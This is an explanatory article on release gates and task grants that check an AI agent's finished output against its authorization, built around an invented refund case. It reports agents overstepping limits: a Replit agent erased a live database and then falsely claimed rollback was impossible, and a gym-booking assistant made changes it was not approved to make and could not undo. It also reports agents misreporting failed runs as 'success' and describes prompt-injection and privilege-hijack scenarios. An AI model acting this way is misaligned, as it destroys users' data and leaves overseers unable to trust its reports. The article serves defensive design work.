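# Release gates for AI agent outputs: how a finished result is checked before it leaves a process

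## What a release gate decides

A release gate decides whether an AI agent's finished result, such as a customer reply, a report or a code change, may leave the process in which the agent produced it. The gate sits outside the AI model and compares the result, and the record of how the agent arrived at it, with the permission the agent had for the task. It can release the result, refuse it, or hold it until a named condition is true or a person decides. A company whose agents write to customers without a gate has in effect decided to release every reply.

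### Agents, tool calls and runs

People use the word "agent" loosely. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, emphasizes who chooses the steps, defining an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use while working on a task. This choice separates an agent from ordinary software, which, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) observes, typically follows steps its developers set in advance.

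A tool is a function that the model can request, such as a lookup in an order database or a payment. Each request is a tool call. The model only produces text, so when that text contains a tool call, the surrounding software (the harness) carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which continues from there.

A run is one execution of one task, from request to result. OpenAI's *Running agents*, part of the documentation for its agent toolkit, describes a loop in which the software calls the model and inspects the output. If the output contains tool calls, the software executes them and calls the model again. If the model hands the work to another specialist agent, the loop continues with that agent. When the model produces a final answer and no tool work remains, the loop stops and returns a result to the application that started it.

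At that point the result is a value in a program's memory, and the application can email it, post it to a ticket or throw it away. A release gate checks the result after the loop ends and before anyone outside the process sees it. Developers can bypass this check by accident, because the same toolkit can stream text while the model is still generating it. OpenAI advises developers to wait for the stream to finish before they treat a run as settled. An application that passes the stream straight to a customer has released most of the reply before there is a complete result to check.

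### A refund case

In this invented example, a customer of an online shop asks for a refund of $240, and the shop's support agent gets the ticket. The agent has a task grant, a short-lived, machine-readable authorization that covers only this run. The grant lets the agent read the order, draft a reply and refund up to $100. It also names two steps as required evidence, looking up the order and checking the refund policy. Each step must leave an evidence event, a record that a service writes when the step takes place and that the agent cannot write.

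The agent calls the refund tool for the full $240. The call goes through a tool executor, a service that checks each call against the grant, runs it if it is allowed, and records what happened. The executor denies the call because $240 is over the limit. The customer's record also contains a fraud-risk note meant for staff, and the email address on the ticket differs from the one on the customer's account. The agent ends its run with a polite, fluent reply.

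The reply's tone doesn't show whether it is fit to send. The reply might falsely promise that the $240 is on its way. It might say that a colleague is reviewing the amount when the case has not reached a colleague. It might include a phrase from the fraud note. Or it might be accurate but go to a stranger because the address is wrong. Someone who reads only the reply is unlikely to catch any of these faults, because they lie in how the text relates to the run that produced it.

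### Broda's design

Eric Broda, who co-wrote the O'Reilly book *Agentic Mesh*, described a gate for such situations in a four-part 2026 series on enterprise agent security, published in the newsletter of the same name. His architecture has three layers: identity, the task grant and enforcement. Identity establishes which agent is acting, and the task grant sets what that agent may do in one run. For enforcement, services outside the agent compare each of its requests with the grant before anything happens. The opening article, *Agents Are Here. They Are Multiplying*, explains that enforcement is kept outside because an agent that polices its own limits could reason its way past them.

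A service that Broda calls the Trust Authority checks a registry of approved agents, skills and tools and issues the grant. The agent never holds a database password or a payment key. It presents the grant and the action it wants to the tool executor, which can allow, deny or hold the action. Broda complains that most agent platforms can only allow it. A hold suits a request that lacks an approval, or one where the risk has changed since the task began. Every service involved records what it allowed, denied, held or executed, so the run leaves a chain of records that does not depend on the agent's own account.

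The release gate reads that chain. Release needs its own authorization even though the executor has already vetted each call. Agentic Mesh's *Secure Agent Authorization*, the third article of the series, argues that drafting a customer email is a different act from sending it, just as preparing a code change is different from merging it, and that many failures become business failures only when output leaves the workspace. Broda's final article lists seven things for the gate to inspect, and the refund case includes something to inspect under each.

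| What the gate inspects | Meaning | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Task grant | The authorization for this run, including its limits on release | Covers a draft reply and refunds up to $100 |
| Required evidence | Service-written records of the steps the task demands | Order lookup and refund-policy check |
| Denied requests | Tool calls or data access that policy or a person refused | The $240 refund |
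| Unresolved exceptions | Departures from the expected path that nothing has closed yet | No decision on the amount above $100 |
| Data classification | A label for how sensitive data is and who may receive it | The fraud-risk note, for staff only |
| Destination | The recipient and the channel | An address that does not match the account |
| Applicable policy | Company rules that apply to this kind of output | The shop's rules on refunds and customer mail |

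Broda says the gate should hold a correct-looking customer response if the agent produced it without the required evidence event or after a denied tool request. In the refund case, the denied refund is enough reason to hold the reply, even if both evidence events are on record and every sentence of the reply is true.

The rule treats earlier events in the run as a reason to hold the text. This is sensible when the text alone doesn't show whether it is true, but it means that an honest reply ("I was unable to issue this refund") is held along with a false promise. Broda's articles don't explain how a gate should distinguish the two, but they do outline a hold elsewhere in a run. An invoice agent that finds a vendor's bank details changed within the last 24 hours should stop, record the reason, request a fraud review and continue only if someone grants it further authority.

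Broda's design is one practitioner's architecture, not a standard. He argues from press reports of agents that deleted databases or changed cloud environments, and he offers no measurements of a gate in operation. Parts of the design match OpenAI's guide for security chiefs, which tells them to require an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers, and warns that a valid credential does not authorize everything an agent could do with it. The guide recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, such as a payment limit in the payment system, and does not describe a single checkpoint at the end of a run. It also cites a proposal on authentication and authorization for agents, which is still an individual draft and not an internet standard.

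### Two older principles

The logic of the gate is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) listed eight design principles for computers that several people share. Broda's articles do not cite the paper, but most of his design follows two of its principles.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder extended the demand beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They also distrusted reusing the remembered result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. This is a good reason for a release gate to recheck the grant at the end of a run, as a manager may have cancelled the task or withdrawn an approval while the support agent was writing. Agentic Mesh accordingly puts customer communication among the high-risk actions that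 should go back to the Trust Authority for a live decision, while a routine read-only lookup needs only a local check of the signed grant.

The principle also applies to which channels the gate covers. A gate on the reply channel does not check an email that the agent sends through a tool during its run, or a message that the application sends by itself. Agentic Mesh counts a release path hidden in application code as a gap in the boundary.

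Fail-safe defaults means refusing access unless there is explicit permission for it. The argument for this approach is that its mistakes are easier to notice. A faulty mechanism of this kind tends to refuse something it should have allowed, and users soon complain. A mechanism that allows everything except what it recognises as forbidden tends to fail by allowing too much, and nobody may notice in normal use.

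If the service storing the evidence events goes down in the refund case, a gate that releases unless it finds a problem will send the reply. A gate that requires the two events will withhold the reply because it can't find them. Engineers call this failing closed, and Agentic Mesh prescribes it for conditions including a missing or expired grant, an unavailable registry and a failed validation.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper covers programs' access to stored information rather than the sending of replies, but one of its examples comes close to a release decision. An airline might deny its (human) reservation agents the authority to print passenger lists, so that a police request for one reaches the right level of management first. Saltzer and Schroeder also called their principles warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves a careful review, which may find the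 violation harmless.

In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its job needs, had become a staple of security work, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". A release gate depends heavily on complete mediation, which engineers have found difficult to maintain.

### Three checks that resemble a release gate

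A check on each tool call runs earlier than a release gate but covers less. Agent Axiom's *Chapter 4. Tool Gateway, Approval, and Audit Trail*, from an online guide to building agent systems, describes a gateway that accepts only listed tools, validates their arguments, stops a call before it has any effect and routes dangerous operations to a person. In its support example, the agent may read the knowledge base freely but needs a manager's approval to create a ticket. A check of this kind worked in the refund case, and no money moved, but the run continued. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, the documentation for a control in its coding platform, an agent can likewise continue after a person rejects a call. It receives a rejection signal and may try another approach or stop. A check that examines only tool calls does not cover the text the agent writes afterwards.

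The line between a release gate and a tool-call check blurs when the agent sends its reply through an email tool, because sending is then a tool call. A release gate can be placed at that call. It examines the record of the whole run, while an ordinary call check tests whether the tool may be called with those arguments.

A release gate still shares a weakness with call checks. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, points out that policy enforcement depends on the information used to request an action. A release gate likewise depends on its records. If the order lookup returned the wrong customer's order but the service recorded a success, the evidence event exists even though the reply is wrong.

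A content filter examines the text. Agent Axiom recommends several measures for outputs, including redacting personal data, masking passwords and access tokens, confirming that retrieved material belongs to the right client organisation, and restricting where messages may go. Some of this overlaps with a gate's work on data classification and destination, and a gate could well use a filter as one of its checks. But a filter that looks for secrets and offensive words has no reason to stop the sentence "Your refund of $240 is on its way", even if the executor's record shows that no refund took place.

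Software teams also use "release gate" to mean the approval of a new version for deployment. PeasantsAI, the documentation of a tool for managing agents, shows a command that moves a support agent from testing to production. The command fails if the agent scores below a threshold in its evaluation, if a comparison of components flags a high-risk one, or if the release manager has not approved. A team makes that decision once per version, while a release gate in Broda's sense applies to each result. An agent version that passed its evaluation can still write the wrong reply about one customer's $240.

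### A reply that had already gone out

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a chatbot answer that a customer acted on before the airline acknowledged it was misleading. On November 11, 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a webpage with the opposite rule, that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought the flights and applied within a week. In February 2023, after months of correspondence, an airline representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. An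 update could help later customers, but not Moffatt, who had already paid for the flights and taken them.

Air Canada argued to the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no duty to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

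The sum was small, and the decision is a modest precedent because, as Business Law Today notes, it did not come from a court. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the case is not evidence about agents with tools. The tribunal did hold Air Canada responsible for the chatbot's text once a customer had relied on it. Other releases can do more harm than a wrong statement about fares. A fare difference can be repaid, but disclosure of private data, as OpenAI warns, cannot always be undone. If the support agent's reply included the fraud-risk note and went to a stranger, a later correction would not undo the disclosure.

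A release gate might not have stopped the Air Canada reply. If a policy check had been required and there was no record of a lookup of the bereavement rules, Broda's rule would have held the reply. If the lookup was on record, something would still have had to compare the 90-day promise with the rule on the webpage, because an evidence event doesn't make that comparison.

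## The task grant as the yardstick for release

A company can use an agent's identity to check which agent wrote a reply, who is responsible for that agent and whether it is still approved, but not whether the reply may go to a particular customer, because one agent does many kinds of work. Agentic Mesh describes a support agent that might summarize a case, propose a refund or draft a response to a regulator, all under the same identity. A case summary can stay with colleagues, while a lawyer would probably want to read the response to the regulator before it goes out. A release rule attached to the identity would have to be loose enough to allow all of this work.

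A role is also not enough to authorize a particular action. A job title may make an employee eligible to handle invoices, but a particular payment can still need a budget check and someone else's approval. Similarly, in Broda's design, identity and role only make an agent eligible for a task, and its authority comes from the task grant.

A trusted identity can also disguise misuse. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with partner agencies in four other countries, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems and email. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under the agent's name.

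### The grant in the refund case

A grant starts with a request for work. Coordinating software matches the request to a task that the company has already defined, then asks the Trust Authority for permission. The Trust Authority checks the agent's approval, the requester's authority, the data involved and the current policy, and it can refuse. If it agrees, it signs a grant before the agent starts. For the refund ticket, the grant might look like this:

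```
agent:              support-agent, version 12
task:               refund-request, definition 4
run:                R-58812
requester:          refund workflow, for ticket 4471
policy version:     refunds-2026-09
tools:              read order, read customer record,
                    check refund policy, draft reply,
                    issue refund (at most $100 in total)
data domains:       the order and customer named in the ticket
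required evidence:  order lookup, refund-policy check
release limits:
  kind of result:   customer reply
  destination:      email address on the customer's account
issued:             14:02
expires:            14:32, or when the task ends
signature:          Trust Authority
```

The values are invented, but the fields follow Broda's list, which also covers the session and the environment the agent runs in. The requester is the shop's refund workflow rather than the customer, who can ask for $240 but can't authorize the shop to pay it. The policy version shows which refund rules applied when the Trust Authority issued the grant.

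The $100 limit needs the words "in total" because a limit on each call would let the agent pay the $240 as three refunds of $80.

The release limits are separate from the tools. This agent has a tool for drafting a reply but not for sending it. The shop's application sends the email, but only if the gate releases it.

### Checking a result against the grant

Agentic Mesh lists the gate's checks but doesn't put them in order. It makes sense to start with the grant itself, since a comparison with a forged or expired grant is worthless. In the refund case, the gate could proceed as follows:

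1. It verifies the signature. A valid signature shows that the Trust Authority issued this grant and that nobody has since changed the $100 limit to $1,000.
2. It checks the expiry time and asks the Trust Authority whether the grant is still in force. The agent finished its reply at 14:11, but the task stays open until the gate has decided. Nobody has cancelled the grant, so the check continues.
3. It compares the run number in the grant with the run number in the tool executor's records. Without this comparison, a reply from one run could leave under a more generous grant for another ticket.
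4. It compares the kind of result with the release limits. A customer reply passes. A spreadsheet of the customer's past orders would fail, even if the agent had permission to read every order in it.
5. It looks up the email address on the customer's account and compares it with the address on the reply. The two differ, so the gate holds the reply.

A reply that passed all five steps would still face the checks on evidence, denied requests and data labels.

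In the last step, some service has to turn the description "email address on the customer's account" into an actual address. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish finding a permitted recipient from adding a new one. In their example, a trusted directory identifies Alice as the contact a grant allows, while a document the agent has retrieved contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The agent can use the directory as evidence of whom the grant already permits, but copying in Bob would widen the disclosure, and the document gives the agent no authority to do that.

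The shop's account database is like the directory, and the address on the ticket is like the request to include Bob. The customer may have a good reason for writing from a new address, but someone with authority still has to approve that address before the reply can go there.

### Drafting, sending, merging and paying

A draft message can be thrown away, but sending it discloses information to someone else. Merging a code change puts it into a codebase that colleagues rely on. They can reverse the change, but they may not be able to undo what the software did in the meantime. After a payment, the company may have to ask for its money back. If one permission covers both preparing and carrying out any of these actions, the company cannot stop the agent between the two steps.

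An agent also needs separate permissions earlier in a run, because access to a document doesn't include authority to transmit it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant that prepares a report from approved records needs one permission to read the records, another to disclose them to an outside analysis service, another to share the draft with a reviewing agent and another to send the report to its recipient.

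Careful limits can also disappear when one system translates them for another. Suppose a user permits an assistant to send a particular summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the credential issued from it only says that the assistant may send mail. The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and would deliver the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang write the condition that this breaks as

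α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E gives the effects those controls allow, and α describes those effects in the policy's terms. ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. Every effect the controls allow must therefore be one the policy permits.

In the refund case, a mail service that accepts any message from the support application breaks the condition. The release gate can add the missing restriction by checking the recipient before passing the message on, but only if the application can't reach the mail service another way.

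### Authority that changes during a run

Broda would end a grant before its expiry time if the task or session ends, the policy changes, the company suspends the agent, or a high-risk exception needs fresh approval. Revoking the grant can prevent a future data access or refund, but once the agent has submitted a request, cancelling it requires the cooperation of the service handling it. Revocation also can't recall a message that has already reached someone's inbox.

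Suppose the agent requests an $80 refund, the connection times out, and a manager then revokes the grant. The revocation blocks a second attempt but doesn't establish whether the first one went through. Until the payment service confirms the outcome, the gate has no basis for releasing a reply that promises or denies the refund.

Broda's design also allows a task's authority to grow through a supplemental grant, an additional authorization for the same task. If a manager approves the full $240 while the run is on hold, such a grant lets the executor make the payment. The approval has to become a record that services can check, so a chat message from the manager saying "fine, go ahead" isn't enough. A higher refund limit doesn't change where the reply may go.

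When one agent passes work to another, Broda has the first agent pass on a narrower, derived grant. If the support agent asks a translation agent to put the reply into French, the translator needs the draft but not the order database, the refund tool or permission to release anything. The derived grant records which task it came from.

Narrow grants can still add up to too much authority. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Both obey their limits, but together they buy two items. Two refund agents with $100 each could pay out $200. The remedy is a shared total from which each agent must reserve an amount before spending it. The check and the reservation must happen in a single step so that two agents can't claim the same money.

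Payment systems already use such reservations, along with fixed identifiers that let them recognize a repeated request. These identifiers are less dependable with agents, because after a timeout an agent may change the amount, split the request or switch to another tool, and the service may not recognize the new request as a repeat.

### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

*The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock, Cloudflare, August 2026) proposes that a run should lose authority as it touches sensitive data. Before the run starts, the system takes an approved task template and keeps only the permissions that the requester, the agent service and the data owners also allow. These permissions are the run's capability ceiling, and nothing that happens later can raise it.

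A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet narrows an agent's permissions before its model receives protected data. The company lists in advance the protected events, such as reading a certain kind of record, and the capabilities that each event removes. When the agent requests protected data, the harness receives the response but keeps it from the model. Every component that enforces policy then switches to the narrower permissions, clears its stored decisions and confirms the change, and the network closes affected connections. The model gets the data only after all the confirmations arrive.

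Silverlock's example is an agent that reconciles a finance team's accounts each night. It starts with permission to fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, contact vendor support and post a summary to the finance team's channel. The processor's report is protected, so the system closes the paths to the processor and vendor support before the model sees the report. In one of the ledgers, an attacker has planted an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow it, but the harness blocks the attempt.

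The original grant lists vendor support as a permitted destination, but the current grant does not. A release gate that relied on a copy from the start of the run would let the account history go to vendor support, so the gate has to check the current grant.

The same could happen in the refund case. Suppose that reading the fraud-risk note counts as a protected event and removes the customer's address as a destination. The 14:02 grant allows a reply to the customer, but the current one allows only a message to staff. This would protect the note, but it would also block most of the shop's legitimate replies, because the agent reads the customer record in most refund runs. Silverlock acknowledges that broad rules block harmless activity.

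The reconciliation agent can still post its summary because the summary has a fixed form, with a status and some totals but no free text. A trusted component checks and stores it, and the agent can only ask for the stored version to go to the finance channel. A shop could similarly use a form letter that states the outcome and the amount. The letter would have no room for a phrase from the fraud note, but it would also leave out much of the explanation that makes an agent's reply useful.

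Broda and Silverlock disagree about how to give an agent more authority. Under Broda's design, the manager's approval of $240 can extend the current run. Silverlock would require a separate new task, and any protected data passed to it would normally keep its restrictions. This guards against an agent asking for more authority because of something an attacker put in the data it read. But starting again takes time, and it may be more protection than the shop needs for a refund that a manager has already examined.

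The choice affects which errors an outdated grant can cause. In Silverlock's model, authority only shrinks, so a gate using an old copy can release too much. With supplemental grants, the gate can also hold a reply about a refund that the manager has approved.

Silverlock's article presents a reference architecture and no test results. It also assumes that each run acts under one authority, fixed in advance. An agent in a shared channel may work for both Alice, who can see revenue figures, and Bob, who can't. If the agent answers Bob using a source only Alice can read, it leaks the figures, and Silverlock doesn't claim to have solved this problem.

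### Existing authorization standards

Parts of a task grant already exist in OAuth, a widely used framework for giving one application limited access to another. Its usual permissions, called scopes, suit broad requests such as reading a profile. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), a proposed internet standard, added structured permissions that can specify a single payment of €123.50 to Merchant A and the account to pay it into. The standard requires servers to refuse any request that contains an unrecognized field.

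In this format, values listed together apply in every combination, so a request for "read" and "write" access to "contacts" and "photos" covers all four pairings. If a shop listed "draft" and "send" beside "customer" and "fraud team", the entry would permit the agent to send to the customer, even if the shop only meant it to draft for the customer and send to the fraud team. The shop would need two separate entries to set those release limits.

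Lodderstedt and colleagues also note that there is no standard way to tell whether one request is for more access than another. Permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. A system that issues narrower grants to sub-agents therefore needs its own rules for what counts as narrower.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token that would carry the identity of the user and of the software, together with the authorization context, through a chain of calls inside one trusted domain. The IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) adapts this for AI agents. In it, a token service replaces the token at each handover between agents but preserves the identities set at the start. This could help a gate trace a reply back to the original request. Both documents are drafts, and the customer's inbox lies outside the trusted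 domain, so a company would still have to write its own release limits.

### What the cyber agencies recommend

On May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced the six agencies' joint guidance, whose advice on privilege is close to the idea of a task grant. Under the guidance, agents should have only the access a task needs, with credentials that expire when the task is complete. A central service should verify identity and authority for each request at runtime, and high-impact actions should need credentials issued at the moment of use. The agencies also recommend integrity checks on task definitions, so that nobody can change what a task allows unnoticed.

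The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would forbid agents to change their own privileges. An agent could delegate without specific approval only if the delegation had an explicit expiry and the chain of grants was recorded. Extra rights for a sub-task should end as soon as the sub-task does.

In one of the guidance's hypothetical scenarios, which is close to the refund case, a support agent looks up account information and relies on remembered authorization decisions. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component uses those decisions to reach account-management functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario illustrates why an earlier "allow" shouldn't be enough to authorize a later request.

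The agencies call for human approval of high-impact outputs as well as actions, and they want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A shop that followed this advice strictly might not give its support agent access to fraud notes.

### When the task is vague

All these checks compare a result with a grant, and a grant that permits too much can make them useless. Suppose the shop defines the refund task as "resolve the ticket to the customer's satisfaction", allows every support tool and lets replies go to any address "as needed". Even if it has a valid signature, a short expiry and the right run number, the grant now permits both the $240 refund and the address on the ticket, so the reply passes all five steps.

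In Zhou and Zhang's account of planning, a plan π must satisfy A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and G is the set available under the grant. If G contains almost everything, almost every plan meets the condition. Even a grant limited to what one plan needs can be too broad, because another plan might need less. For example, their report assistant could process the approved records locally, or it could retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside service. The task can be done without any of the permissions that the second plan needs for the outside service.

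The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a real case on August 11. According to ABC News, an AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to book classes beyond the permitted timeframe. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user hadn't explicitly approved and the agent couldn't undo. A grant that allowed the assistant only to create bookings in the user's name and within the normal booking period would have ruled out both actions, if the booking system had enforced it. A release gate on the assistant's final message would have run only after the changes were made.

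Broda treats weak task definitions, such as "Fix the production issue", as security gaps. A better definition names the systems the agent may inspect, the code it may edit and the tests it may run, and lists the operations that need approval or are prohibited. The joint guidance similarly recommends constrained objectives with explicit prohibitions. It also suggests using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, though that agent would need a clear policy to apply.

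People often don't know what a task will require until the work has begun. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing a limited exploration first, then seeking a plan that fits the existing grant and asking separately for any further permissions. In the refund case, the agent could read the order and the refund policy before it has permission to pay or to write to anyone. Some research systems use a model to choose the permissions from the task description. Cryptography can then stop a sub-agent from widening those permissions, but it can't correct them if the model chose badly.

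Writing precise definitions takes work, and narrow ones cause complaints. A shop that allows replies only to the address on file will hold messages to customers who have changed their email. Silverlock observes that policy owners may grant too much to avoid support tickets, and proposes reusable task templates so that they write one policy per kind of task rather than one per run. A review of past runs can then suggest removing permissions that agents never use, or adding some where denials keep blocking legitimate work. A person has to judge each suggestion, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and a permission that no run has used may be meant for a rare emergency.

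## Required evidence and how the gate verifies it

The grant for the refund ticket requires two steps, an order lookup and a refund-policy check. The gate looks for the services' own evidence events because the agent, as a language model, can write that it completed both steps whether or not it did.

*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides on controlling what agents do, concludes that an agent's own report is not evidence. It cites an incident from July 2025, when an agent on the coding platform Replit changed a live database during a code freeze and erased records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent then wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible. The restore worked, but at the time the agent's account was the only record.

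Storing an agent's status report in a database doesn't make it more reliable if the agent still writes it. In AppWorld, a benchmark of chores in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, the agent ends a run by writing "success" or "fail" to a supervisor's database, and separate tests check what changed in the apps. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had written a status, and found that the status was "success" in 75.8% of them. These runs came from two agent designs that at least sometimes reported failure; Advani left out two others that wrote "success" every time they finished. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o, so current agents may do better, but a gate that reads this field would still rely on the agent's assessment of its own work.

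### What an evidence event contains

For the refund ticket, which concerns order 7361, the order service might write this event:

```
event:            E-90317
run:              R-58812
step:             order lookup
requested by:     support-agent, version 12
input:            order 7361
outcome:          ran, succeeded
object returned:  order 7316
output hash:      9f3c...e1
time:             14:03:12
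issuer:           order service
signature:        order service
```

The event has separate entries for the order the agent requested and the order the service returned. The two orders differ here, and the gate will need both entries.

*Epistemic Guard* (2026), a design for supervising agents that use tools, records the outcome on each receipt with an error code and two flags, one for whether the tool ran and one for whether it succeeded. With a single "failed" flag, the gate couldn't distinguish a lookup that broke off halfway from one that never started.

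The output hash is a short fingerprint computed from the returned data. If anyone alters the data, the fingerprint no longer matches. The gate can use it to confirm that a stored copy of the order is the one the service sent, and the log doesn't have to hold the customer's details.

The signature keeps the agent from inventing events. In the system described in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software around the model runs each tool, signs a receipt with a secret key and stores it. The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but never the key. If it cites an identifier that doesn't exist, the software will find no matching receipt. The signature covers the tool's name, the hashes and the time, but not the receipt's result count, so a gate that relied on that count would have to recount the results from the output.

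*Epistemic Guard* also labels information by origin and provides no way to sign anything labelled as the model's narration or as untrusted tool text. A web page containing the words "refund policy checked" therefore can't become an evidence event.

The event should come from the service that did the work, because that service can record what happened. If the support application wrote "order lookup complete" whenever the agent moved to the next stage, the log would show only that the agent had moved on, and nothing about the order. Who signs the record also matters to outsiders. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that in Agent Receipts, an open format, the agent platform signs the receipts for its own conduct, and proposes that the service receiving the agent's request attest to them instead. The shop can rely on its own order service for its gate, but in a dispute over whether it paid a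 refund, a receipt from the payment provider would be more convincing.

### The rule

For each required step s, the gate searches the log for an event e that meets all of these conditions:

- issuer(e) ∈ Iₛ
- run(e) = r
- outcome(e) ∈ Oₛ
- now − time(e) ≤ dₛ
- object(e) = object(result)

Iₛ is the set of services allowed to confirm the step, r is the current run, Oₛ is the set of acceptable outcomes and dₛ is the maximum age of the event. The last condition requires the event and the result to concern the same thing, such as the same order. If any required step has no event that meets all the conditions, the gate withholds the result.

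In the refund case, the order service returned order 7316 when asked for order 7361, perhaps because of a faulty search index. The agent doesn't notice and asks the policy service whether order 7316 qualifies for a refund. Both services are authorized issuers, both events carry run number R-58812, both steps succeeded, and the older event is eight minutes old when the agent finishes at 14:11. The two events also agree with each other. They fail only the last condition, because they concern order 7316 and the ticket concerns order 7361, so the gate holds the reply.

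To catch this, the gate has to compare the order number in the ticket with the object returned. The executor couldn't have caught it because the agent's request was correct. The gate also can't rely on the order number in the agent's reply, which may repeat the mistake. If the customer mistyped the number in the ticket, though, all the records will match and the reply will still be about the wrong order.

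Which check results the gate should accept depends on the reply. A policy check that finds an order ineligible for a refund supports a reply declining the refund, but not one granting it.

The company has to write these requirements before the run. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) describes a similar check for agents that answer questions using tools, and there too the agent doesn't write the requirements during a run. It is stricter than the rule above because it traces every value in the answer. The agent must submit each value with the receipts it came from and the operation that produced it. The operation must come from a fixed list that includes sums, differences and sorting. A verifier accepts the answer as complete only if every check passes. If the shop did this, an agent that wrote "$240" would have to cite the order's item prices and name the operation as a sum. This works for amounts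 and dates, but the gate has to compare a sentence such as "a colleague is looking into it" with the record in other ways.

### Old events and changed facts

The run condition matters when someone restarts a run. Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026), in *Agent Mesh* (not Broda's *Agentic Mesh*), studied 147 recorded failures on a platform where agents write and test software. One log was outside the area that the platform cleaned between attempts, so it accumulated 21 events over six invocations of the same task. A test that expected exactly one event also counted events from earlier invocations, so it failed a component that worked correctly.

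If the refund run crashes and restarts under the same run number, the release gate could mistakenly count an order lookup from before the crash towards the new attempt, even if the agent never repeats the lookup. The event therefore also needs an attempt number, unless the company is content to reuse the earlier lookup.

How recent an event must be depends on how quickly the facts can change. A return policy may stay the same for months, while a colleague could refund the order at any moment. The UT Austin slides recommend rechecking such conditions at the last responsible moment. In their example, an agent publishes a makeup quiz, and the software confirms just before publication that no student has attempted the quiz and that the recipient list is unchanged. Similarly, just before releasing a reply that promises $240, the shop could check with the payment service whether someone has already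 refunded the order.

Evidence for a code change applies only to the exact version of the code that was tested. A test that passed at 14:05 is not evidence for code that the agent edited at 14:08, even in the same run. Shaikh and colleagues' platform attaches fingerprints of the code, the computing environment and the check to each test result. If two results with identical fingerprints differ, the platform sets the evidence aside rather than repeating the test until it passes.

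### Authorized, executed and changed

Logs often blur three different facts by using words such as "allowed", "completed" and "success" loosely. Suppose a manager has approved the full $240 and the agent calls the refund tool again.

| Fact | Record that shows it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The executor authorized the call | A permission decision | The executor may never have sent the request |
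| The call ran | An execution record with the payment service's answer | The payment service may have queued the refund and rejected it later |
| The refund exists | The payment service's own record, read afterwards | The customer's bank may not have credited the money yet |

Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the documentation for an agent platform, describes a permission record called a "tool-access decision" event. It lists the user, the tool, and whether the caller's permissions allow the tool call. A log of these events could show that the agent had permission to issue the refund but contain nothing about the refund itself. Solace also logs denials as warnings but grants at the debug level, a lower level that developers use for detail, so a company that stored only warnings and errors would lose the grants.

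A record that a call ran successfully can be almost as uninformative. On the platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied, an agent that checked other agents' work made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes. Every call returned success, so no error-based alarm could go off, and the loop ended only when a person stopped the run. In other cases, the software built without errors, but the finished application had no styling or its menu led to pages that didn't exist. The team found these faults by starting the whole application and using it as a browser would.

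### Effect receipts and reading the state back

An effect receipt links an approved action to the change that followed. Before execution, UT Austin's receipt holds the intended action, a fingerprint of the starting state, the predicted effects and a plan for undoing them. During execution, the software adds who approved the action, which conditions it rechecked and what credentials the tool had. Afterwards, the software adds the effects it observed and the identifiers of anything the outside system created.

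For the $240 refund, the receipt might begin with the order's refundable balance of $240 and the prediction that this balance will fall to zero. The executor then adds the manager's approval and confirms that the balance is still $240. After calling the payment service, the executor adds the service's refund number, looks up that refund in a separate, read-only request, and compares the amount, order and status with the prediction.

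The separate request is necessary because the response to the original call may only mean "request received". In many cases, it also shows whether a call that timed out went through. If the service shows the refund as pending, the gate can release a reply saying that the shop has submitted the refund, but not one saying that the money has arrived.

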